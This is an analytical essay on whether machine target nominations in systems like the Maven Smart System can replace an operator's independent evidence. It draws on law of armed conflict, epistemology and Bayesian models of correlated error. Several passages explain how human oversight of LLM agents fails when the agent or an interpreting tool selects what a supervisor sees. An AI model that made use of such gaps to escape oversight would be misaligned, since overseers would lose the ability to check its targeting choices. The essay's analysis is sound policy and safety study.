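# Can Better Machine Outputs Replace Operators' Own Evidence in Military Targeting?

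## What does an operator know when a machine proposes a target?

A military decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. Armed forces adopted these systems because drones and satellites record far more than analysts can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Software can search the same imagery quickly and make nominations. A nomination is a proposal, by a machine or an analyst, to treat a particular object or person as a target. Someone then accepts or rejects the nomination, and people disagree about what that person must know for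 the acceptance to count as a judgment.

The American Maven Smart System is a well-documented example. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply computer vision (software that recognizes objects in images) to drone footage. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it left after its employees protested. The data company Palantir replaced it and builds the current software. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how an Army corps developed the system in exercises, classes it as decision support, meaning that it helps soldiers pick out targets and carries their requests up the chain of command.

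The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that the Marines opened accounts to authorized personnel at every echelon from October 1. The Pentagon office that supports Maven took the name Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

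According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. At the conference that Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. This average is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on a given target, since many people work in parallel and staffs draw up long target lists before a war starts.

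Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, and that Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The rate was a goal, and a team could divide the work differently, but the calculation gives some idea of how long a person might have to look for other evidence. CSIS holds that Maven's speed does not reduce rigor, but the figures it offers measure speed and headcount, not how often reviewers caught wrong labels.

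### From sensor to strike

First, a satellite or drone collects raw imagery of an area, which is pictures or video without a machine's labels. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer, described in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* how in 2023 his corps used optical images and synthetic-aperture radar, which forms a picture from radar echoes and so works through cloud and at night. Raw imagery is already incomplete, because it covers only where somebody chose to point the sensor and doesn't show what happened between passes.

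Computer-vision models then search each image for the classes of object that their developers trained them to find, such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. Maven marks detections with yellow boxes. Models of this type normally score every candidate and discard those below a threshold, so the analyst sees only the rest. If the model misses a launcher, nothing on the screen indicates the error. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm had got worse as the weather changed, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. The officer's account for the Field Artillery Association lists low bandwidth use as one of the tool's merits, which raises the question of how much of the full image reaches a unit on a slow link.

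Fusion combines the detections with data from other sources. The Maven installation at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Vincent lists drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data among the inputs. The map outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike places in blue. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering such material and 3 percent analyzing it, so an operator benefits greatly from having it on one map.

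The operator also loses separate evidence channels when fusion combines them into a single picture. An evidence channel is a route by which information about the situation reaches the operator. A blue outline around a hospital, for example, is only as reliable as the list it is based on. To judge that outline, an operator would need its provenance, the record of where the information came from, when someone collected it and what processed it.

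Language models add another layer of inference. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Anthropic's Claude was added to Maven in late 2024, and commanders could then generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations. (The Pentagon has since told its contractors to remove Claude from their military products.) A former technology chief of Maven, cited by CSIS, said such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. An operator who reads such a pattern is reading a conclusion drawn from detections, which were themselves conclusions drawn from pixels.

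At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Stanley showed that turning a detection into a nomination takes three clicks. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a web page about the talk, reproduces the transcript and captions the screens. A menu beside the boxed vehicle has an option to nominate it, and the vehicle then becomes a card on a board that moves from column to column. The software ranks the forces that could attack it. In the captions, the target is named "Computer Vision Detection", and beside the name is the weapon's time to target, four minutes and 23 seconds. The card shows how an uncertain label can appear beside precise numbers about something else, though a demonstration at a vendor's conference is weak evidence about a real operations room.

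Staff then vet the proposed target by checking whether the intelligence behind it is accurate and current, and validate it by checking whether an attack would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. At the corps described in the Field Artillery Association article, analysts accepted or rejected the model's detections, and staff vetted and validated targets against standards that the commander had approved beforehand. Those standards cover which kinds of target matter most, how good the information must be and which weapon suits which target. The artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts all looked at the same live layer of detections. This helps them work together, but two reviewers may agree because both are looking at the same mistake. Correlated error, the tendency of two sources to be wrong about the same cases, can therefore affect people as well as sensors. Reviewers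 may also see different information about the same case, because Maven restricts data and changes its display by role and clearance, as Probasco notes.

The person with authority then orders the strike, and the same software brings back video of the result. Stanley recalled in the talk that people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems to reach this point. Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and open to error, and there is little reason to doubt it. But an analyst who went between disconnected terminals collecting printouts also got several separate views of the same place.

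### A truck and a lawful target

The vision models in this chain identify what kind of thing is in the picture, but approval to strike depends on its status, which is whether it is a lawful target now. Probasco lists identifying potential targets and filtering them down to lawful ones as separate steps in the process that soldiers practice.

A correct label settles more for some objects than for others. A mobile missile launcher is a weapon by design, so a correct label settles much of the question of whether it is a target. The operator still has to find out whether the launcher is a decoy or a wreck, whether it has moved since the satellite passed, and who is standing near it. But Project Maven's early models also detected cars and people, as Stanley says in Flecto's transcript, and a correct label of "car" settles almost nothing. A truck full of rockets can look the same from above as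 a truck full of flour. They differ in who is driving and where the load came from, and a picture of the roof shows neither.

Suppose that a model is right 95 percent of the time when it reports a truck, and that 60 percent of the trucks on a certain road tonight belong to the enemy's army. The chance that a reported truck is an enemy truck is then 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 percent. An operator who read the 95 percent as the chance of a lawful target would be badly wrong, even though the figure is accurate for detecting trucks. Analysts who accept or reject detections of object classes can help raise the model's accuracy, but their feedback doesn't change the share of trucks that belong to the enemy.

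Buildings pose the same difficulty over longer periods, because their use can change while the structure remains. People can also get a target's status wrong without software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others blamed human-built target lists for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

### What the operator may have in hand

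Suppose the software has put a box around a vehicle and labeled it a missile launcher. Operators who receive that nomination can be in very different positions to judge it.

| What the operator has | Example | What the operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A bare label | A box marked "launcher" | Only an absurd proposal, such as a launcher in open water |
| A label with an uncertainty output | "Launcher 70%, fuel truck 25%" | That the model finds this case hard |
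| The data the machine used | The satellite image without the box | That the model misread the image |
| Evidence the machine never had | A scout's report, or drone video from an hour later | That the image was misleading or out of date |

An uncertainty output indicates how likely the machine is to be wrong. It can be a probability, a set of possible labels or a refusal to answer. Its value depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches results. Claims made at 90 percent confidence should be right 90 percent of the time. Wording may also matter. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, suggests that operators might respond differently to a 95 percent probability that a target is hostile than to the equivalent 5 percent probability that it is not.

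An operator has independent access when at least one source of evidence has errors that do not depend on the errors of the machine that nominated the target. The scout's report clearly qualifies. Raw imagery is a harder case because the analyst and the model work from the same pixels. A trained analyst may spot a fuel truck that the model took for a launcher, and to that extent the analyst's look is a separate check, but a good inflatable decoy may fool both.

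Extra evidence can be an independent check on a nomination even when it sits inside the same software. A Maven user can switch between types of sensor without leaving the map, and an intercepted radio call on that map is independent of a nomination based only on a satellite image. Once the software uses the call to produce the nomination, the call is no longer a separate check. So each source that a force adds to the machine's inputs may improve the nominations but leave the operator with less evidence to test them against.

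### Two views of the approval

The dispute is partly about meaningful human control, the standard that people must shape decisions to use force in substance as well as in form. According to the Modern War Institute article, the phrase first appeared in a 2013 report by the British organization Article 36. The organization wanted operators to have adequate information about the target area and about why a particular object was identified as a target. It also wanted a positive human action to start an attack, and accountability afterward. Pentagon policy instead uses the term "appropriate human judgment". Trabucco objects that the law of armed conflict already requires the information. Article 36 had autonomous weapons in mind, but its demand for information applies equally to a Maven nomination. The demand does not specify which channel the information should come through.

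Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without weighing other available evidence, as when an operator ignores the drone feed on the next screen. Operators who have nothing to check the advice against face a separate problem, which no training in vigilance would fix.

One position holds that an approval is a real judgment only if the operator has evidence that the machine did not supply. On this view, an operator who has only the machine's output can decide how far to trust the machine, but that is a different decision from whether a particular truck is a target. A more careful output still comes from the same source, and whatever caused the model to misidentify the truck may also have distorted its estimate of its own reliability. Raw imagery, another intelligence source or a report from the ground could give the operator a reason to refuse that is about the truck itself.

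The other position is that an operator knows enough to decide if the machine reports its uncertainty well. Commanders have always acted on reports they could not check, relying on what they knew about how reliable the source was and where it tended to go wrong. If the machine's stated confidence matches how often it is right, an operator can decide how much risk to accept, send the doubtful cases back for more work and approve the rest. Further evidence takes time and staff to examine, and it can be wrong too. On this view, the operator exercises judgment by weighing a known chance of error against what is at stake, and a second look at the picture is useful only when it would change that chance.

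## Why would judgment need evidence that the machine did not supply?

The argument for independent access starts with what a person's approval is supposed to contribute. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) notes that people have different reasons for wanting a human in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Some want safer weapons or a person to hold responsible, while others think that human dignity or stable institutions require it. As a minimum that would serve all these aims, she proposes that human judgment must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened. An explanation of why a force hit one truck and not the one behind it, for example, would have to include something a person thought about that choice.

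Davidovic uses "explanation" in the everyday sense, meaning the factors people would cite first when asked why something happened. A click on an approval button is necessary for the strike, as electricity is, but the click by itself doesn't explain the strike in this sense.

Davidovic's argument does not cover all of Maven. She writes about agents built on large language models, which break a goal into steps, use sensors and databases, and choose what to do next. If such an agent has stored a record that the shade of trees altered a vehicle's color last time, it may now accept a lower level of confidence, or send another sensor to look, without human approval. The agent has then determined how much evidence is enough, which a person used to decide. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have got with agents that merge battlefield data, though she expects such agents to spread.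 She also accepts that human involvement can reduce the risks of ordinary object recognition software, which draws Maven's yellow boxes.

She thinks a final human decision comes too late for agents that merge data. She compares the operator to a prosecutor who depends on a police officer. The officer reports that someone resembling the accused was near the scene and that the accused owns the same type of gun the killer used, but he leaves out a video that gives the accused an alibi. The prosecutor reasons correctly from everything in the file and charges an innocent person. What the officer included and left out explains much more of the mistake than the prosecutor's signature on the charging papers does.

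### From the prosecutor to a second source

The comparison is good, but it doesn't yet show that an operator needs independent evidence. The officer's fault was leaving something out, and a complete file from the same officer would have saved the accused. So the lesson could be that machines should disclose everything they used and discarded, and Davidovic does not call for separate evidence channels. Still, the prosecutor can't tell from an incomplete file that something is missing. To find out, she would need either the officer's evidence log or a source independent of the officer, such as a defense lawyer or her own investigator.

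A defender of independent access therefore has to add some steps to Davidovic's opening claim. The full argument could run like this:

1. An approval is a judgment about a target only if it helps explain why the force struck that target.
2. It helps explain the strike only if the operator would have been more likely to refuse had the target been unlawful.
3. The machine sometimes gives an unlawful target the same output as a lawful one.
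4. An operator who sees only the output has no reason to treat those two cases differently.

When the machine is mistaken about a target, the operator's approval is a judgment about that target only if the operator also has evidence that doesn't contain the same mistake.

We can hardly deny that people who see identical screens have identical grounds for acting, and we can safely assume that an imperfect machine sometimes gives the same output for right and wrong nominations. How often this happens depends on the quality of the machine's uncertainty output, and it would never happen if the machine marked all its errors as doubtful. The most disputable claim is that an approval must respond to the truth about the particular target, because people approve many things, from prescriptions to bridge designs, based on a source's general record.

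A defender of machine outputs could also accept Davidovic's standard and say that operators already meet it. Suppose a commander forbids strikes on vehicles below 95 percent confidence. If a truck at 80 percent is spared, the commander's decision explains why. That decision is a real human contribution, but it explains the pattern of strikes, not the individual mistake. If a truck at 97 percent turns out to have carried flour, the threshold explains why the force accepted some errors of this sort, but the machine's assessment of the scene explains why the error fell on this driver. Control over the pattern may satisfy someone who wants human judgment for the sake of safety, but probably not someone who wants to know who answers for the driver's death.

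### Three objections and Davidovic's replies

Davidovic considers the objection that human judgment can enter earlier, when people design and test the system. Diplomats have already stretched "human control" to cover work done before deployment, and nobody, including Davidovic, thinks a person must decide every step. But she thinks earlier judgment can be too far removed from an action to explain it. An agent turns a commander's instruction into smaller goals and reorders them as events change, and its memory of past missions alters how it interprets new ones. After enough of these changes, neither the developer's intention nor the commander's accounts for the choice of a particular target. She admits that how far is too far is one of the most important open questions in the debate.

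She takes more seriously the objection that people could supervise the agents as they work. She says true oversight would satisfy at least some of those who want human judgment, but she doubts it is feasible. The agents process too much material, too fast and too unpredictably, for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI tool to interpret what they are doing. That tool would choose what to show the supervisor, who would then face the same problem as the prosecutor. This argument works against a supervisor who tries to follow everything, but less well against one who checks a few random nominations against other sources, as auditors do when they have more records than they can read.

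The last objection, that a person still makes the final decision to strike, is the closest to current practice. Davidovic answers with the example of the prosecutor and adds in a footnote that operators now judge something different. People trained to supervise agents judge whether the agents are performing as expected, rather than what is standing at a particular crossroads, and the two judgments require different training.

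Her recommendations are more pessimistic than the case for independent access. She considers a ban on such agents in data fusion unrealistic, and advises governments to stop treating human judgment as the central safeguard where it can't have any effect. She recommends that they focus instead on testing, on guardrails that a language model does not interpret, and on limits on how far removed a human decision may be from the outcome. A supporter of independent access would say that she gives up too early, because if the problem is that an agent chose all the evidence, a force could keep some evidence outside the agent's control.

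### The older demand for awareness of the target area

Campaigners asked for something similar long before language models reached operations rooms. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which the British roboticist Noel Sharkey helped to found, is a group of academics who want limits on autonomous weapons. Its *Guidelines for the Human Control of Weapons Systems* (2018) describes an ideal in which the commander or operator has full awareness of the target area and its context for every attack, and the operator can notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning. It also calls for active thought about the target, enough time for that thought, and a quick way to abort the attack.

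Sharkey's *Staying in the Loop* (2016) ranks human control in five levels. At the first and highest level, a person deliberates about a target before starting an attack. At the second, the software lists targets and a person chooses from them, which Sharkey would accept if the person deliberates properly about each choice. At the third, the software picks a target and a person approves it, which Sharkey rejects because of automation bias. At the fourth, the person has only a short time to veto, and at the fifth, the person has no part. A nomination on Maven's board could be at the second or third level, depending on whether staff choose among the cards or approve them as they arrive.

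Requiring full awareness, taken literally, is too strict. For more than a century, gunners have fired at map coordinates beyond their sight, relying on an observer's report or a photograph, and few people think that they exercised no judgment. Awareness also does not guarantee independence, since an operator's detailed view of the target area could come entirely from one piece of software. It is more defensible to require that operators be able to notice change. A machine's nomination can only reflect the data it had, so an operator needs information more recent than the nomination to notice that a school bus has since pulled up.

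### Relying on what one cannot check

The strongest reply is that people rightly depend on sources they can't check, and could know very little otherwise. The philosopher John Hardwig made this case in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He cited a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or vouched for all of the work. Each had good reason to think that the others had good reasons, and Hardwig held that this is enough for rational belief. He also argued that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because a layperson who insists on weighing an expert's evidence will probably weigh it badly.

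Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that when people conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons on the question rather than be added to them. The reason is that someone who mostly follows a better source but sometimes overrules it on a hunch will usually end up with a worse record than the source. In targeting, an operator who overrules a well-tested model on the basis of a blurry image may make things worse for the people on the ground.

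Both philosophers had human experts in mind. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the point to computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which defends a view they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a person may justifiably believe the result of a computation that nobody can follow step by step, if the process gives correct results most of the time. The evidence for that comes from testing the software against known cases, checking that its results hold up when conditions vary, reviewing its past successes and failures, and asking experts, none of which requires examining the particular case again.

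Flight instruments support the case for deferring to a machine, but only up to a point. A pilot in thick cloud soon loses any sense of which way is up, so instructors teach pilots to trust the attitude indicator over what their bodies feel. Instructors also teach them to compare that indicator with the altimeter, the compass and the airspeed indicator, and airliners carry a standby in case the main display fails. Pilots defer to instruments as a group partly because they can catch an error in any one of them.

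Targeting also lacks some of the conditions that make deference reasonable elsewhere. A system's track record depends on knowing how past strikes turned out, but after a strike on a truck it can be hard to establish what the truck was carrying or who was driving it. If nobody finds out, the force may record a mistaken strike as a success, making the system's record look better than it is. Armies, unlike physicists, also face opponents who study their detectors and build decoys to fool them. Finally, being entitled to believe a result is different from being entitled to act on it. Durán himself made this point with Karin Jongsma in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), which argues that a trustworthy output from a medical AI does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it.

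Wood and Rebera (2026) offer a military version of the reply in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that soldiers can responsibly use systems nobody fully understands if they have good character, trained judgment and a minimum of knowledge about how the system works. They think judgment matters because a machine may correctly identify an enemy soldier and still miss a reason not to attack. Yet in their own example of a safe arrangement, the human reviewer's character would have been of little use without video. A security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and the reviewer sees on the video that the person has no weapon.

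Hardwig's example of the physicists suggests that the demand for independent access should apply to the team rather than to each member. No single author held all the evidence, but someone in the group had checked each part. An approving officer might similarly depend on staff, as long as they have actually looked at other sources and can stop the nomination. The corps that the Field Artillery Association described would not obviously meet this requirement, because its intelligence officer and imagery analysts shared one layer of detections.

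### Could the operator say no?

One test of both positions is whether the operator could reject a nomination when the machine is wrong, for a reason connected with the error. An operator who rejected one in ten nominations at random would stop some mistaken strikes, but only by luck. So the operator must have something that makes refusal more likely when the nomination is wrong than when it is right.

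A bare label fails the test unless the proposal is absurd. An uncertainty output does better, but good calibration isn't enough. If a machine whose stated confidence is accurate nominates ten trucks at 90 percent each, the operator knows that about one of them is a mistake. But the ten cards look alike, so the operator can't pick out the wrong one and can only approve or refuse them all. If the machine instead puts eight trucks at near certainty and two at 50 percent, the average is still 90 percent and the calibration may be just as good, but the operator can send the two doubtful trucks back for more work. An uncertainty output therefore passes the test for mistakes to which the machine assigns low confidence, but not for those to which it assigns high confidence.

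Independent evidence can catch a model's confident mistake. If drone video shows people unloading sacks of flour, the operator can reject the target, whatever number is on the card. But video of a truck with its cover closed is useless even though it is independent of the model's errors, because it gives no hint of the load. A second source helps only to the extent that it changes the probability that the model is right. Even good video doesn't help an operator who has no time to watch it or no authority to reject the target.

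Zagzebski's rule does badly on this test because operators who have replaced their own reasons with the machine's verdict will approve every one of its confident errors. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes the general objection that people who set aside all of their own reasons have no way left to recognize when an authority is badly wrong. A defender can answer that the test counts only one kind of mistake. Operators with a second source will also reject some correct nominations, and a missed launcher can kill people too. That answer is fair, because passing the test shows that an operator's judgment can make a difference in an individual case but doesn't establish that decisions are better overall.

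The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. If nearly all of a machine's errors came with low confidence, an operator with a good uncertainty output could reject nearly all of them, and the case for a second source would be weak. If many errors come with high confidence, the operator needs other evidence. The answer may also differ by type of target, because correctly identifying some objects does less to establish whether they may be attacked. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. A model could correctly label the bus with high confidence, and its output would give the operator no reason to refuse the strike, even though the bus was carrying civilians again.

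### What counts as verifying a target

The same question arises in law under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military and that the law does not forbid attacking them. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol. The Pentagon's law of war manual nonetheless calls for feasible precautions to verify targets, and since 2023 its guidance has been that commanders should presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

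How much the duty requires depends on the word "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances of the time, both military and humanitarian. It added that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of the information from all sources that is reasonably available to them. Several other states have made similar declarations. The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so a commander who does this and turns out to be wrong hasn't broken it.

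On a permissive reading, machine output alone can satisfy Article 57. The article does not mention a second source or human observation. The Red Cross's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols* (1987), a standard reference on the treaty, accepts that planners cannot be expected to know the target personally and will rely on information from others. If tests show that the system identifies this kind of target better than an analyst, and no other source is available before the target moves, consulting the system may be all that is feasible.

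A stricter reading starts from the word "verify". To verify a claim is to check it, and on this view the machine that proposed the target can't also check it. The same passage of the commentary says that even slight doubt obliges planners to call for more information and, if need be, order further reconnaissance. By that standard, reporting uncertainty well is not enough. A card that gives a 30 percent chance of a fuel truck records the doubt, so a commander who strikes without looking further would find it harder to justify the strike than one who saw only the word "launcher". But "even slight doubt" can't be taken literally, since no intelligence is free of doubt and armies would never be able to attack.

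A middle reading makes the duty depend on what the force has available, and it fits the wording best. If a drone is already overhead and the force could use it to check the truck in time, it is hard to say that a force that doesn't check has done everything feasible, however high the machine's score. If there is no drone and the launcher is about to fire, the output may be enough. Lawyers could still disagree about how much effort and delay a second look justifies when the first source is very good.

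Responsibility also depends on who made the second look impossible. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal wrote in 2000 that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets. It said they must also direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets, but it allowed some discretion over which means to use. By that standard, a force that sets a pace of about a minute per decision can't simply plead that its operators had no time to check. It is still unsettled how far back this responsibility reaches and whether it covers buying sensors.

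### The UN text on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing a more specific rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. On September 4, 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the group defined these weapons as combinations of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

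A nomination that waits for a person's approval seems to fall outside that definition, but the boundary is less firm than it looks because the definition depends on what a system can do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said before the adoption that a system's purpose does not matter, only its capability. Software that could pass a target straight to a weapon might therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon, even in a force that always requires a person to click first. Sari argues that the wording could cover sensors and data-processing software that merely might contribute to an attack. The chair also distinguished between cases where personnel choose a particular formation themselves and cases where they choose a class of targets and the system selects within it. Choosing only the class does not take a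 system out of the definition.

For weapons that are covered, the group requires "control and human judgment". The order of those words was disputed. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the final session, urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns. Greece also preferred the earlier order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey recorded its understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a meeting the following week, where Russia's delegate said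 that states should decide the forms of control for themselves. Austria's delegate complained there that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

The December 2025 draft has more detail on what judgment and control would involve. Under it, states should keep a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, including the effects of how the system identifies and selects targets. They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and be able to switch the weapon off in time. Operators should be trained in what the system can and can't do, and have interfaces they can understand. The draft doesn't require them to have evidence about the target from any source other than the system. An operator who knew the machine's general reliability and nothing else about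 the target could meet most of the draft's provisions.

The closest the GGE on LAWS draft comes to providing for independent access to evidence is a single request that states prevent automation bias as far as possible. This is of little use to operators who have only the machine's output, since they have no other evidence to neglect. States may revisit the issue, because the treaty's review conference on November 21 gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and that governments will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted.

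## How much does a second source add, and when does it add nothing?

A commander who could send a drone to look at a truck before striking it needs some idea of how much the look would add to the machine's assessment. According to probability theory, that depends more on how often the second source repeats the machine's mistakes than on how good the source is in general.

### Multiplying the odds

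The calculation is easiest in odds. If 100 objects out of 1,000 are hostile, the odds that a randomly chosen object is hostile are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears when an object is hostile divided by how often it appears when an object is harmless. With two sources, the rule is:

Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of one source × likelihood ratio of the other

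Prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and posterior odds are the odds afterward. The rule is valid only when the two sources' errors are independent given the truth. If one source mistakes a harmless object for a hostile one, the other must be no more likely to make that mistake than it would be with any other harmless object. Likewise, if one source misses a hostile object, the other must be no more likely to miss it than any other hostile object. Independent sources can still agree most of the time, because both respond to what is there.

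Suppose a machine examines the 1,000 objects and flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is 19, because it flags 95 percent of hostile objects and 5 percent of harmless ones. A flag therefore raises the odds that an object is hostile from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of 68 percent. Counting gives the same result, since 95 of the 140 flags are correct.

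The operator now checks each flag against an independent source that confirms 90 percent of hostile objects and 10 percent of harmless ones. A confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the odds that a flagged object is hostile to 19 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. On average, the source confirms 85.5 of the flagged hostile objects and 4.5 of the harmless ones. An operator who approves only confirmed flags spares 40.5 harmless objects but also rejects 9.5 real targets. The check also doesn't recover the five hostile objects that the machine never flagged.

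Suppose instead that the source wrongly confirms 80 percent of the machine's false alarms, perhaps because both mistake the same kind of farm vehicle for a launcher. It still confirms 85.5 hostile objects, but also 36 harmless ones, so a confirmed flag is right only 70 percent of the time. The operator still loses 9.5 real targets and spares only nine harmless objects. When the source does not confirm a flag, the object is slightly more likely to be hostile than not.

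An ordinary test of the second source could miss this problem. If the source wrongly confirms 36 of the machine's 45 false alarms and 54 of the other 855 harmless objects, its overall false-alarm rate is 10 percent, the same as the independent source's. To detect the problem, a force would have to test the source on the machine's false alarms, and in war it often doesn't find out which alarms were false.

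Independent confirmation is particularly valuable when targets are rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is only 6.5 percent, too low to justify a risky treatment. After two independent flags, it is 83.1 percent, which might be high enough.

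### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal as how much it would reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if used perfectly. The joint value of the human's and the machine's signals is the reduction from having both. They subtract the value of the human's signal from the joint value to find what the machine adds. Subtracting the value of the machine's signal instead gives what an operator's own evidence adds to the machine's output, which is the quantity at issue in targeting.

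That added value can be much larger or smaller than the value of the operator's evidence alone. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) describes two signals that are worthless separately and decisive together. Recognition codes work this way, because an observer learns nothing about a truck from either the code it transmits or the day's list of codes alone. At the other extreme, an expert's reading of an image may add almost nothing to the output of a machine that has already extracted everything useful from the image.

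Amin and colleagues study the cases in between by imagining a large pool of small clues. The person has some of them and the machine has some, and the overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. If a better machine just draws more clues from the same pool, the overlap stays about the same. It can change when the machine gets a new kind of sensor or when people start looking at different things.

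An operator who understood perfectly how the machine's evidence overlapped with their own could never do worse by seeing its output. But people often exhibit correlation neglect, treating sources that share evidence as if they were independent. In the farm vehicle case, an operator who did this would think a confirmed flag was 95 percent likely to be correct when the true figure was 70 percent. Of about 120 confirmed objects, the operator would expect six to be harmless when 36 actually were.

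In the model, a person who doesn't account for overlap with the machine's clues still benefits from any machine if they already have less than half of those clues. Above half, a weak machine makes the person less accurate than they would be alone, and only a stronger one helps. Suppose an operator's background knowledge and own evidence deserve equal weight, and the machine only repeats the evidence. By the paper's formula, counting that evidence twice raises the operator's expected squared error by about 11 percent. With the same weights, once overlap passes 75 percent, no machine lets the pair beat both the person alone and the machine alone.

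This helps the case for relying on machine outputs, because if there is any overlap, a machine that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than with a person who double-counts the shared evidence. But under the same formula, an operator whose evidence is wholly separate improves on the machine however good it becomes, provided that the operator knows how reliable each source is. So the model supports giving operators evidence that the machine lacks, and counts against giving them more views of what the machine has already used.

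The model is mathematical and covers only estimates of a quantity, and nobody has measured the overlap in an operations room. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions, where a more capable AI can again make a person who neglects overlap less accurate. Bennouna adds that too little trust in the machine may partly cancel the double-counting. In his analysis of ChatBench, a dataset of people working with chatbots, assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Correlation neglect is therefore a real risk, but we can't assume that operators always rely too much on the machine.

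### Measuring what a source adds

A force could use the measures in Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, to judge whether a channel is worth maintaining. They reason that any information a person or machine has used will show up in its decisions. They calculate the best score an ideal decision-maker could reach from those decisions alone, and then from the decisions plus a new source. The difference, called the agent-complementary information value, is near zero if the source is irrelevant or if the decisions already reflect what it contains.

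In the worked example, the measure gives very different values for the two second sources, although both have the same overall hit rate and false-alarm rate. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, calculated over the machine's 140 flags. An ideal decision-maker who knows only that the machine flagged an object has an expected error of 0.218. The independent source cuts this to 0.086, while the source that repeats the machine's false alarms cuts it only to 0.214. The independent source's reduction is about 32 times as large.

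Guo and colleagues also define an instance-level value, which applies to one particular reading. For the independent source, a failure to confirm is worth about three times as much as a confirmation, because it moves the probability further, from 68 percent to 19. An operator who looks at other evidence only to confirm a nomination may therefore stop looking too early.

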